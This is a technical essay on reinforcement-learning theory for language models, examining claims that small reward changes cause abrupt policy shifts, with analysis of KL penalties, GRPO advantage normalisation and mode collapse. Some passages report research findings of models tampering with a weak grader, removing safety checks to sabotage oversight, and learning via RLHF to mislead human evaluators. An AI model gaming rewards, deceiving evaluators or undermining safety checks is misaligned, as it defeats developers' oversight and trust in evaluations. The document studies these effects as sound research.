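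The overall rate of tampering might still change gradually. If the problems vary evenly in difficulty, from p = 0 to p = 1, the optimal policy tampers on a fraction 1 − q of them. The same improvement in the grader then lowers the overall rate only from 61% to 59%, although the policy reverses completely on some problems. Researchers would have to examine individual problems to see the jumps. Wang and colleagues compared only the two graders, so we can't tell from their results whether the change between them is sudden.

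The weak grader also affected behaviour that it never scored. Wang and colleagues gave both copies questions that required tools that neither had, and the copy that had learned to cheat was more likely to answer confidently. It was also more likely to sabotage oversight, for example by removing safety checks to make a system more efficient. Neither copy gave any misaligned answers on the main evaluation, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the difference.

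### Does direction matter more than size?

Xu also cites experiments that added a penalty based on a model's visible reasoning, after which the model's behaviour changed in kind instead of simply improving. He concedes that nobody knows how large that change to the reward was, but replies that in his theory "the direction of the perturbation is more important than its scale".

When responses tie for the highest reward, even the smallest bonus changes the optimal policy if it favours one of them. Without a tie, the change in reward must also be large enough to close the action gap.

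The reply also doesn't help with the evidence. If a model's rate of cheating fell steadily by one percentage point for every 0.01 of penalty, a penalty of 0.8 would take it from 80% to zero. An experiment that compared only no penalty with a penalty of 0.8 would show the same large drop whether the change was smooth or sudden, so the size of the reward change has to be known before the result counts as evidence of a cliff. Xu concedes something similar about experiments that altered the mix of training data, and he acknowledges that his theory lacks systematic empirical tests.

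### Better at mathematics, worse at following instructions

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built a benchmark called MathIF from 420 mathematics problems with added instructions, such as using no commas, answering in Chinese or staying under 500 words. A program checks whether each response follows the instructions. They trained four Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on about 40,000 ordinary mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. In a second version, they added 0.1 to the reward if the response contained the markers that set off its reasoning.

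In the table, correctness is an average over standard mathematics benchmarks, and obedience is the share of MathIF prompts on which the model followed every instruction. The numbers of prompts in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

| Starting model | Correct: before → after | All instructions followed: before → after | With the 0.1 bonus: correct; all followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.21% → 14.58% | 10.00% → 9.52% (42 → 40) | 11.17%; 10.95% (46) |
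| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.59% → 28.39% | 15.95% → 10.48% (67 → 44) | 24.80%; 14.52% (61) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.91% → 24.88% | 9.28% → 8.33% (39 → 35) | 23.95%; 7.62% (32) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.68% → 32.61% | 9.76% → 7.85% (41 → 33) | 32.66%; 7.86% (33) |

Qwen2.5-7B's correctness doubled, while its obedience fell by a third, or 5.5 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of responses as independent, the standard error of that fall is about 2.3 points, so the fall is probably real. The evidence from the other models is weaker. Qwen2.5-1.5B's obedience fell by only two prompts, which could easily be chance.

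Xu attributes the decline to a reward that left obedience out, which explains only part of it. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on examples of long reasoning, with no reward at all, and Qwen2.5-7B's obedience fell to 7.86%, lower than after reinforcement learning. In three of the four models, this fine-tuning reduced obedience more than reinforcement learning with the incomplete reward did. Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much distance between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's obedience rose from 43.81% to 59.29%.

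Repeating the instruction lowered the model's correctness from 70.00% to 63.81%, which is evidence against the idea that a reward only needs to favor obedience when answers are equally correct. Suppose a developer gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus b for following all the instructions. Repeating the instruction raised the rate of following them all by 15.48 percentage points, so it would increase the average total reward only if b exceeded 0.0619/0.1548, or about 0.40. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a much smaller model, the threshold is about 2. Training might find a better way to combine the two goals, but in both of these models, following instructions more often came with lower accuracy.

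Proposition 3.1 also requires the policy to reach the state where it could do better. In this experiment, the added instructions appeared only in the test. The reward never scored a response to "use no commas", so the decline on such prompts was a side effect of training on other prompts. A bonus for following instructions would have had no effect unless the developers had also added instructions to the training prompts.

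The 0.1 bonus is the closest thing here to a test of reward sensitivity, because its size is known and nothing else about the training changed. Although the bonus rewarded using the markers, not obeying the user, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's obedience from 44 prompts to 61 and lowered its correctness by 3.6 points. The rise in obedience is four percentage points, which is too small to call a cliff and less than two standard errors. The two Math models barely changed. Xu's theory predicts a jump in the use of the markers, which the comparison doesn't measure.

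In another experiment, Fu and colleagues varied the maximum length of a response during training. Responses over the limit earned nothing, so raising the limit changed the reward for some correct answers from 0 to 1. With limits of about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B followed all the instructions on 80, 69, 71 and 60 prompts respectively, compared with 72 before training. The model's behaviour changed fairly gradually despite the large change in reward.

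### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a reward meant to stand in for human judgement. Their models answered questions about long stories and wrote programs. For the questions, they used one reward model based on general preferences and another based on people's evaluations of answers to such questions. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests, although each problem had 34 on average.

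After training, human evaluators' approval of the models' work rose by 9.4 percentage points with the general reward model, 6.0 with the specialised one and 14.3 in programming, but correctness barely improved. The evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes. With the general reward model, they accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7% before training. In programming, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

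Xu suggests that the models may have jumped from a faithful style to a persuasive one. But Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training on one reward, not models trained on two similar rewards, so their experiment can't show a discontinuity. When they trained models on actual correctness as a control, the models improved at the task and misled people much less often when they were wrong. This supports the simpler explanation that the original reward was wrong.

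*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models were never given the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument. The policy itself received only the first few hundred tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000. In 86–88% of cases, this wasn't enough to determine the right answer, so the policy could do little except guess and argue well.

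Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original. When they removed the story but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of training reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The missing story therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the switch of model or the new prompting must also have affected the result.

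The original researchers replied that they limited the information intentionally, because human evaluators often work with limited information too. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't mention this. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human approval can reward deception. Their findings make this an even clearer case of a wrong reward, because a reward model without access to the story has no basis for scoring a true answer above a false one that is argued equally well.

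### A penalty that adds up

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, deliberately changed a reward to get a behaviour they wanted. They trained a reasoning model to match a length given in the prompt. As Xu reports it, the reward for a response of n tokens, when the prompt asks for n* tokens, is

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |n* − n|.

Xu presents the length penalty as a tie-breaker between equally correct answers. The penalty is 0.0003 for each token by which a response misses its target length, so a miss of 10 tokens lowers the reward by 0.003 and a miss of 1,000 lowers it by 0.3. But if the miss exceeds about 3,300 tokens, the penalty is larger than the reward for being right.

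A penalty of that size can favor a less accurate response, not just break ties. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 70% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 40% of the time with 500, and the prompt asks for 500. The long response has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.0003 × 1,500 = 0.25, which is less than the short response's 0.4. With a coefficient of 0.0001, the long response would have the higher expected reward, at 0.55. The best length changes at a coefficient of 0.0002.

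In practice, accuracy does depend on length in this way. Aggarwal and Welleck say their method allows "smoothly trading off computational cost and accuracy", and there would be no trade-off if short and long answers were always equally good. On easy problems, where 500 tokens are as good as 2,000, the penalty probably acts as a tie-breaker. Repeating the training with coefficients ten and a hundred times smaller could separate the two effects. If Xu is right about ties, the optimal policy should still match the requested length on easy problems but depart further from it on hard ones as the coefficient shrinks.

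Xu also offers L1 as an example of how to resolve the conflict between reasoning and following instructions. L1 did learn to control the length of its output, but Fu and colleagues tested two versions of it on MathIF, which also includes other kinds of instruction. Each version followed all the instructions on only 83 of the 420 prompts, about one in five, compared with 72 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

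## How KL and entropy penalties limit the jump

In every jump described so far, the optimal policy maximised only reward. RLHF normally also subtracts a KL penalty, which makes the optimal policy change continuously with the reward. The penalty's coefficient β affects how fast the policy changes, and at some commonly used values the change is almost as abrupt as a jump.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

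Treat a whole response y as one action. The penalised objective is

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses that the policy π writes. If training penalises each token separately and doesn't discount, the penalties add up to this one, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

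The policy with the highest J is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the exponential-tilting formula, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Solve the formula for R(y), substitute the result into J, and simplify:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the only optimum, even when many responses tie for the highest reward.

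Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z, and taking logs gives

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

The log-odds of two responses therefore shift from their value in the reference model by the reward difference divided by β. If the rewards are equal, the two responses keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. In the opening example, with β = 0.1, the bonus of 0.01 for JSON raises its share from 50% to 52.5%, whereas without the penalty the optimal share was 100%.

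### A bound on how far the policy can move

If a developer changes the reward of each response by at most ε, the formula multiplies each response's weight by a factor between exp(−ε/β) and exp(ε/β), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the total weight of any set of responses, such as all those in JSON, changes by a factor in that range, and so does the total weight of all other responses. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of these two totals, so the log-odds of the set move by at most 2ε/β.

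A given shift in log-odds changes a probability most when it carries the probability from below one half to the same distance above it. For a shift of 2ε/β, that largest change is tanh(ε/2β), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises almost in a straight line from zero and levels off at 1. Since this holds for every set of responses, the total variation distance between the two optimal policies is at most

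tanh(ε / 2β).

A bonus only raises rewards, which halves the range of possible reward changes, so a bonus of at most ε moves the policy by at most tanh(ε/4β). For the JSON bonus at β = 0.1, this limit is 0.025, which equals the distance the policy moved.

Xu proves a similar guarantee for an entropy bonus, weighted by a temperature α, which pays the policy for keeping its choices spread out. His Proposition 4.7 bounds the distance between the two policies in each state by

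ε / (2α(1 − γ)).

Xu's proof uses the same approach as his result on optimal values. The entropy bonus replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth version, α log Σ exp(Q/α), which also changes by no more than the largest change in any action's value. The values therefore change by at most ε/(1 − γ), as before. The policy now gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α) instead of picking the action with the highest value, and Xu shows that these probabilities change by at most 1/(2α) in total variation for each unit of change in the values.

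For a single step (γ = 0), his bound is ε/2α. tanh(ε/2α) is close to this for small ε and falls further below it as ε grows. The log-odds argument also tightens his general bound to tanh(ε/(2α(1 − γ))), which can't exceed 1.

Xu states the proposition for an entropy bonus, but it also covers a KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that a KL penalty equals an entropy bonus plus the average log-probability that the reference model gives to the policy's choices. That extra term acts like a part of the reward that the developer's change does not alter, so it drops out of the comparison.

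Xu's bound limits the change at each token, while the tanh bound limits the change in the distribution of whole responses. The tanh bound has no length factor when the reward comes only once, at the end. With a coefficient of 0.001, Xu's bound at γ = 0.99 guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 only if the reward changes by less than 0.000002 per token. The tanh bound guarantees the same distance for a reward change of up to about 0.0002.

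### Why a small β leaves the policy sensitive

Both guarantees restore continuity, but 0.0002 is a very small allowance. For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and the developer gives the rarer one a reward advantage of 0.01.

| β | Factor by which the odds of the rare response rise | Its probability at the optimum | Most that a bonus of 0.01 can move any policy |
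|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.011 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.027 | 0.24 |
| 0.002 | 148 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 22,026 | 0.996 | 0.99 |

The optimum hardly differs from the reference model at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.001 it almost completely reverses the model's preference. Raising the probability of the higher-reward response from 1% to 99.6% increases the reward by 0.0099 and produces a KL divergence of about 4.6. The KL penalty for this change is only 0.0046 at β = 0.001, compared with 0.46 at β = 0.1.

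The change is smooth even at β = 0.001. An advantage of 0.003 gives the rare response a probability of 17%, and an advantage of 0.006 gives it 80%. A developer who tried only advantages of 0 and 0.01 would see what looked like a discontinuous jump.

Xu's training runs used a coefficient of 0.001. They also rescaled the rewards within each group of responses, so the figures above don't directly measure the runs' sensitivity. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners now favour a small fixed β, and many RLVR recipes use no KL term.

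GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the same point about the exponential in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With β = 0.001, which they call commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equally likely responses about 10⁴³ times more probable than the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, the concentration of a policy on a few outputs when many others are also good, because the optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce. However, a response with probability 10⁻⁴³ will never be sampled in practice, so the policy can still collapse.

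The log-odds formula also gives the value of β at which the optimum's preference flips. One of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples has two groups of good outputs, one with a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and the other with a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of about −5.95. The two are equally likely when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and in their simulation the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In the table above, the switch comes at β ≈ 0.0022. So a small change in β can also change the policy a great deal.

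A penalty protects best against reward errors on outputs that the reference model almost never writes. The odd string from the verifier bug has a reward of 2 and a starting probability of one in a million. If every other response earns 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 prints the string only about 2% of the time. This protection weakens quickly as β falls, and at β = 0.05 the policy prints the string 99.8% of the time.

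Turning the KL divergence round doesn't remove the problem. The forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over responses from the reference model instead of the policy. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Applied to the example in the table, this gives the rare response a probability of 0.011 at β = 0.1 and 0.90 at β = 0.001. The second figure is lower than 0.996, but it is still a near-complete reversal. This may matter in practice, because GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO's way of estimating the penalty may have produced the forward version by accident. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also finds a forward penalty vulnerable to excessive rewards.

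### Right-or-wrong rewards and the filtered model

If the reward is only 1 or 0, shrinking β should do less harm, because correct responses all get the same reward, leaving no differences among them for a small β to exaggerate. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that all policies that are always right tie for best unless a penalty is added, which makes the optimum unique. As β approaches zero, this optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the distribution you would get by sampling from the reference model and throwing away every wrong answer.

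The filtered model is also the always-correct policy closest to the reference model. If A is the reference model's accuracy, then for any always-correct policy q,

KL(q ‖ π_ref) = KL(q ‖ filtered model) + log(1/A).

The last term is the same for every such q, so the left side is smallest when q is the filtered model. For β above zero, the optimum differs from the filtered model only by the probability it still leaves on wrong answers, which is

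(1 − A) / (1 − A + A·exp(1/β)).

If the reference model is right 10% of the time, a β of 0.23 is small enough to raise the optimal policy's accuracy to 90%. At β = 0.1, that policy is wrong only about 0.04% of the time.

So a KL penalty supplies a sensible way to break ties, which is the role Xu gives it. But his theorem still applies to the filtered model, because that model is a rule for choosing among exactly optimal policies. In the example of the model that used algebra, diagrams and cases a third of the time each, the filtered model keeps those proportions. But if the developer adds a bonus of 0.01 for algebra before letting β go to zero, the limit is algebra every time. The effect depends on the size of the bonus relative to β. With β = 0.1, algebra's share rises to 36%, and with β = 0.001, to 99.99%.

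GX-Chen and colleagues tested a right-or-wrong reward on a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They prompted it for a random number that was either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which was already the starting model's more likely answer.

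They attribute this collapse to the objective, but the formula doesn't quite support that. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting model's proportions of 1s and 2s, so it would be as one-sided as the trained models only if the starting model had been almost as one-sided. The optimum also never favours the number that was less likely under the starting model, so any run that settled on 2 did not reach it. The training process itself probably contributed to the collapse.

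They then changed the reward slightly. Their method picks a good response that the reference model favours, and the other good responses each get a bonus of β times the log of how many times rarer they are under that model. At β = 0.001, a response a hundred times rarer would get a bonus of 0.0046. Under the tilting formula, this makes all good responses equally likely. Many models trained this way produced 1s and 2s in nearly equal numbers.

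Unlike the single-reward cases Xu cites, this experiment compares two rewards that can be very close. But the bonus grows with β and with the rarity of the response, so it was not always tiny at the higher coefficients tested (up to at least 0.03).

### When the model cannot represent the optimum

The continuity results assume that the model can represent any probability distribution over responses. Jumps can return if it can't.

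Suppose a model writes an opening and a closing quotation mark, each either straight or curly, and gets a reward of 1 if they match. The reference model picks each mark at random. If the trained model can represent any distribution, its optimum at β = 0.1 is to write straight and curly pairs equally often, with almost no mismatches. A bonus of 0.01 for straight pairs raises their share to 52.5%.

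Now suppose the model has to choose the closing mark without access to the opening one. It can match reliably only by using one style nearly all the time, so there are two candidate policies, one nearly always straight and the other nearly always curly. They earn the same reward and are equally far from the reference model, so the penalty favors neither. Any bonus for straight pairs, however small, makes the straight policy the only optimum, and an equally small deduction for straight pairs makes the curly policy the only optimum. At β = 0.1, the two policies differ by more than 0.999 in total variation.

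Without the restriction, the model could mix straight pairs with curly ones, earning the same reward as either candidate at a smaller penalty. A small bonus would then only change the proportions of the mixture. The restricted model can't mix them this way, because using both styles would cause mismatches.

A large enough penalty removes the jump, but only by undoing the training. If p is the probability of a straight mark and m = 2p − 1, the best policies without a bonus satisfy m = tanh(m/2β). This equation has nonzero solutions only when β is below 0.5. As β rises towards 0.5, the two best policies move closer together, and at 0.5 they merge at m = 0. This is the reference model, which matches its quotation marks only half the time.

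Dymetman argues that a similar restriction leads to mode collapse. As β shrinks, any gain in accuracy eventually outweighs any difference in the KL penalty. A language model can easily memorise one correct answer, but it may be unable to reproduce the right proportions of all correct answers. Training with a small β therefore favours policies that are almost always right because they repeat a few safe answers.

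He illustrates this with strings of three symbols from a vocabulary of three. A string is correct if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 possible strings are correct. His restricted model chooses the last symbol knowing only the middle one. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on three strings (000, 111 and 222), and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. With small β, the trained policy ended at a distance of about 0.67 from the filtered model, though he found another policy with the same restriction at a distance of about 0.37. A policy close to the filtered model can still be inaccurate. The restricted policy that best approximated it by another measure, the forward KL divergence, was right only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the reference model.

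The restriction also explains only part of this collapse. In this example, a restricted policy that is always right can use at most three strings, because each middle symbol has to determine the symbol on both sides of it. Dividing its probability among three strings in the reference model's proportions earns the same reward as always writing 000, with a smaller KL penalty. The objective is therefore higher for three strings than for one at every β, so the last stage of the collapse, from three strings to one, must come from gradient ascent failing to find the best restricted policy. Dymetman reports a similar failure for a model with no restriction. Training with a small β collapsed when it started from the reference model, but largely avoided this when it started from a solution for a moderate β.

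Researchers have not settled whether large language models are restricted in a way that matters here. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple verifiers, no standard language model can represent the filtered model. GX-Chen and colleagues treat language models as flexible enough for the unrestricted formula to be a good guide. Neither measures how far a real model falls short of its optimum.

### Collapse on the way to the optimum

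Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame neither the penalty nor the model's limits, but the practice of maximising average reward. They study a model that chooses among a few outcomes by giving each a score and turning the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Under exact gradient ascent, the log-odds of outcomes i and j change at the rate

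p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j,

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. If two outcomes are equally good and both better than average, the more probable one grows faster. Its lead increases even though the reward gives no reason to prefer it.

If a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise, the filtered model would split its answers 60 to 40 between the two correct ones. Under this equation, the split reaches 69 to 31 by the time accuracy is 90%, 83 to 17 at 99%, and 93 to 7 at 99.9%, even though both correct answers earn the same reward.

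Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call collapse inevitable whatever the entropy bonus or KL penalty, because their theorem assumes that the objective is average reward alone, and a penalty changes the objective. In effect, a KL penalty raises the reward of an answer that has become less likely since training began. If the model is unrestricted, the optimum is still close to 60 to 40 when β is small. If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and their equation predicts no change.

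Still, the correction is very weak when β is small. At a split of 93 to 7, a KL penalty with β = 0.001 favours the rarer answer by only about 0.002 in reward, so a run could easily end long before the penalty restored the balance. This may also have happened to the models that had to choose between 1 and 2.

An experiment by Sinha and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a policy to move through a grid to either of two goals with equal rewards. One goal could be reached by 35 paths and the other by 7. If the entropy bonus measures the randomness of the whole path, the optimal policy uses all 42 paths equally and reaches the 7-path goal a sixth of the time. But after training with GRPO and an entropy bonus, the policy went to the 35-path goal nearly 100% of the time.

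Their remedy is to divide each reward by how often its outcome occurs in the current group of samples. The stable policy then gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward, so two outcomes with rewards of 1.01 and 1.00 get 50.2% and 49.8%. On three reasoning tasks with many valid answers, language models trained this way found 44%, 90% and 61% of the answers, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for GRPO. Both methods used a KL penalty.

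The method requires counting outcomes, which is difficult for open-ended text. A reward-proportional policy also gives poor outcomes a lot of probability together if there are many of them. A thousand outcomes with a reward of 0.01 would in total get ten times the probability of one outcome with a reward of 1.

RLVR often makes models more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes this loss to the standard direction of the KL divergence. Dymetman reports that the alternatives tested in that paper improved both measures. He favours measuring the divergence from the filtered model to the policy, which penalises the policy for missing correct answers. The forward penalty that GX-Chen and colleagues criticise instead measures the policy's distance from the reference model, including the wrong answers that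 model gives.

### What smoothing costs

A policy that responds smoothly to the reward has to leave some probability on worse answers. With a KL penalty, the average reward at the optimum falls short of the maximum by at most

β · log(1/A),

where A is now the reference model's probability of giving one of the best responses. This follows from comparing the optimum with a policy that gives only the best responses, in the reference model's proportions, and pays a penalty of exactly that size. Halving β halves this limit on the loss, but it also doubles the rate at which the policy can respond to a small change in the reward.

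For a right-or-wrong reward, β = 0.1 is often a reasonable compromise. It multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 22,026, while an unintended bonus of 0.01 changes the odds by only 10.5%. But the penalty reduces accuracy much more on hard problems. If the reference model finds the right answer once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 is still wrong 31% of the time.

An entropy bonus can sacrifice more reward than a KL penalty, because it spreads probability over all tokens rather than those that are likely under the reference model. Suppose one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 has a value of 1 and all the others have a value of 0. With α = 0.1, the optimal policy chooses the right token only 18% of the time. Each wrong token is very unlikely, but the 99,999 of them together make up the other 82%. Xu warns that a smoothed policy may also keep producing slightly flawed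 or fabricated content if the reward for it is almost as high as for the truth.

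## How the training update magnifies small reward differences

KL and entropy penalties smooth the optimal policy, but the trained policy also depends on how the algorithm converts reward differences into model updates. With the simplest algorithm, a tiny reward difference changes the policy so slowly that the effect is barely visible after an ordinary training run. GRPO rescales rewards before each update, so a bonus of 0.001 can carry as much weight as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

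### Two responses under a plain policy gradient

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and A's reward is δ higher than B's. The model gives each response a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of A, the average reward is B's reward plus pδ.

Plain policy gradient changes each score in proportion to its effect on the average reward. A small rise in A's score raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, and so raises the average reward by δp(1 − p) times as much. A rise in B's score has the opposite effect. So A's score grows at the rate δp(1 − p), B's falls at the same rate, and the log-odds of A grow at twice that rate. Converting log-odds back into a probability brings in another factor of p(1 − p):

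dp/dt = 2δ[p(1 − p)]².

Here t is the number of training steps times the learning rate. Integrating from p = 0.5 gives the time needed to reach any higher p:

t = (1/δ) · [log(p/(1 − p)) + (2p − 1)/(2p(1 − p))].

For p = 0.9 the bracket is about 6.6, so the policy takes 6.6/δ units of time to go from choosing A 50% of the time to 90%. With a reward difference of 1, that is 6.6 units. In the same time, the policy reaches only 58% with a difference of 0.1, and 50.8% with a difference of 0.01. The optimal policy is 100% A in all three cases. After a fixed training time, the policy therefore varies gradually with the reward difference, while the optimal policy switches abruptly when the difference changes sign.

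The equation also bounds how sensitive the policy is to δ. At a fixed time t, p changes with δ at a rate of 2t[p(1 − p)]², which is at most t/8. A KL penalty limits the corresponding slope of the optimum to 1/(4β), so stopping at time t gives the same bound as a penalty with β = 2/t. Longer training makes the policy more sensitive to the reward, and the jump appears only in the limit as t → ∞.

The probability of a rare response changes even more slowly. If A starts at 1%, it needs about 54/δ units to reach 50%. Shang and colleagues' guarantee for reward errors on outputs that the starting model almost never produces relies on this effect.

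### What GRPO does to the rewards

GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one a score, usually called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + c),

where c is a very small constant that prevents division by zero. The update then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

If four answers in a group of eight correct answers earn a format bonus of 0.001, the mean reward is 1.0005 and every reward is 0.0005 away from it. The standard deviation is also 0.0005, so the advantages are about +1 and −1. The table compares this group with three others.

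| Eight responses | Reward minus the mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Four right, four wrong | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 |
| All right, four with a bonus of 0.001 | +0.0005, −0.0005 | +1, −1 |
| Four right, two of them with the bonus, and four wrong | +0.501, +0.500, −0.500 | +1.001, +0.999, −1.000 |
| All right, no bonus | 0 | 0 |

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for a group with two reward values. If a fraction ρ of the responses has the higher reward, their advantage is √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and the others' is −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The size of the gap between the rewards cancels out, so if one response in eight has the higher reward, its advantage is 2.6 whether the gap is 0.001 or 1.

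The same cancellation happens in the two-response equation. With large groups, the standard deviation is δ√(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it leaves

dp/dt = 2[p(1 − p)]^(3/2).

The move from 50% to 90% now takes 2.7 units of time for any positive δ. With a bonus of 0.001, plain policy gradient would need about 2,500 times as long. A deduction of 0.001 takes the policy from 50% to 10% in the same 2.7 units, and with no bonus or deduction it stays at 50%. So the jump that disappeared under plain policy gradient returns, now in the trained policy after a short run.

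It comes back only in groups where nothing else varies. In the third group of the table, the bonus separates two correct answers by just 0.002, because the gap between right and wrong dominates the standard deviation. A model that is right half the time gets all eight answers right in 0.4% of groups, while a model that is right 95% of the time does so in 66% of them. A format bonus can therefore look harmless early in a run and take over once the model has mastered the problems. (How the division affects several rewards that a developer adds together is a further question, which comes up again later.)

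The constant c makes the advantages change continuously with the bonus, but usually very steeply. When half the group gets a bonus of δ, the advantages are ±(δ/2)/(δ/2 + c). If c is one millionth, a bonus of 0.001 still gives ±0.998, and the advantages fall to ±0.33 only when the bonus is one millionth. With a much larger constant, c = 0.1, the bonus of 0.001 gives ±0.005, while the reward difference between right and wrong answers still gives ±0.83.

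Developers can also subtract the mean without dividing, as in the middle column of the table. The bonus then has a thousandth of the weight of correctness. He and colleagues dropped the division for the opposite reason, because it was hiding large differences that the model needed to learn from.

He and colleagues wanted a model that answers only when it is confident enough. The prompt states a target confidence p, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer, and −p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 0.11 when the target is 10% and 9 when it is 90%. Earlier researchers had trained on this reward with GRPO and found that the target had no effect on the model's behavior. He and colleagues reproduced this failure, with the model declining equally often at targets of 10%, 50% and 90%. In most groups of sampled answers, only one or two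 of the three outcomes occurred, so dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards canceled out the size of the penalty. Without the division, their model declined about 19% of the time at a target of 10% and 49% at 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

Removing the division also let prompts with large rewards dominate the update, which can destabilise training. He and colleagues had to shrink the rewards at high targets gradually over the run, so their improvement came from both changes together.

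### When every response earns the same

The last row of the table shows the opposite extreme. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, even if every answer is wrong.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) had already proved a version of this for the plain policy gradient. For any prompt, the gradient's size is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the length of the response and on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. The bound does not depend on the average reward, so a model that is almost always wrong in the same way learns as little from a prompt as one that is almost always right.

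Researchers looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards with almost no variation. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between the initial variation in a prompt's reward and how much that reward changed was 0.48 under reinforcement learning but only 0.05 under supervised training. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses did not solve the problem, but a short supervised phase beforehand helped. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

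Razin and colleagues also point out that Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't help, because it rescales the update for the whole batch and leaves the relative weight of each prompt unchanged. This rescaling also limits the benefit of removing GRPO's division. If almost every group in a batch contains only correct answers, the tiny bonus provides most of the remaining signal, and Adam may enlarge it again.

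GRPO's division compensates for low reward variation within a group, but it provides no signal when every attempt gets the same reward. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 85% of groups. Ding (2026), in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, calls such problems "cliff" prompts, a different sense of the word from the earlier ones. LSPO briefly trains a small temporary add-on to the model on the known solutions, samples again with the add-on in place, and puts any successful answers into the group. Across five runs, this gave about 43% of the all-wrong groups a usable signal. Peak scores, averaged over 16 combinations of benchmark and number of attempts, were 3.8 points higher than with the same training without the add-on.

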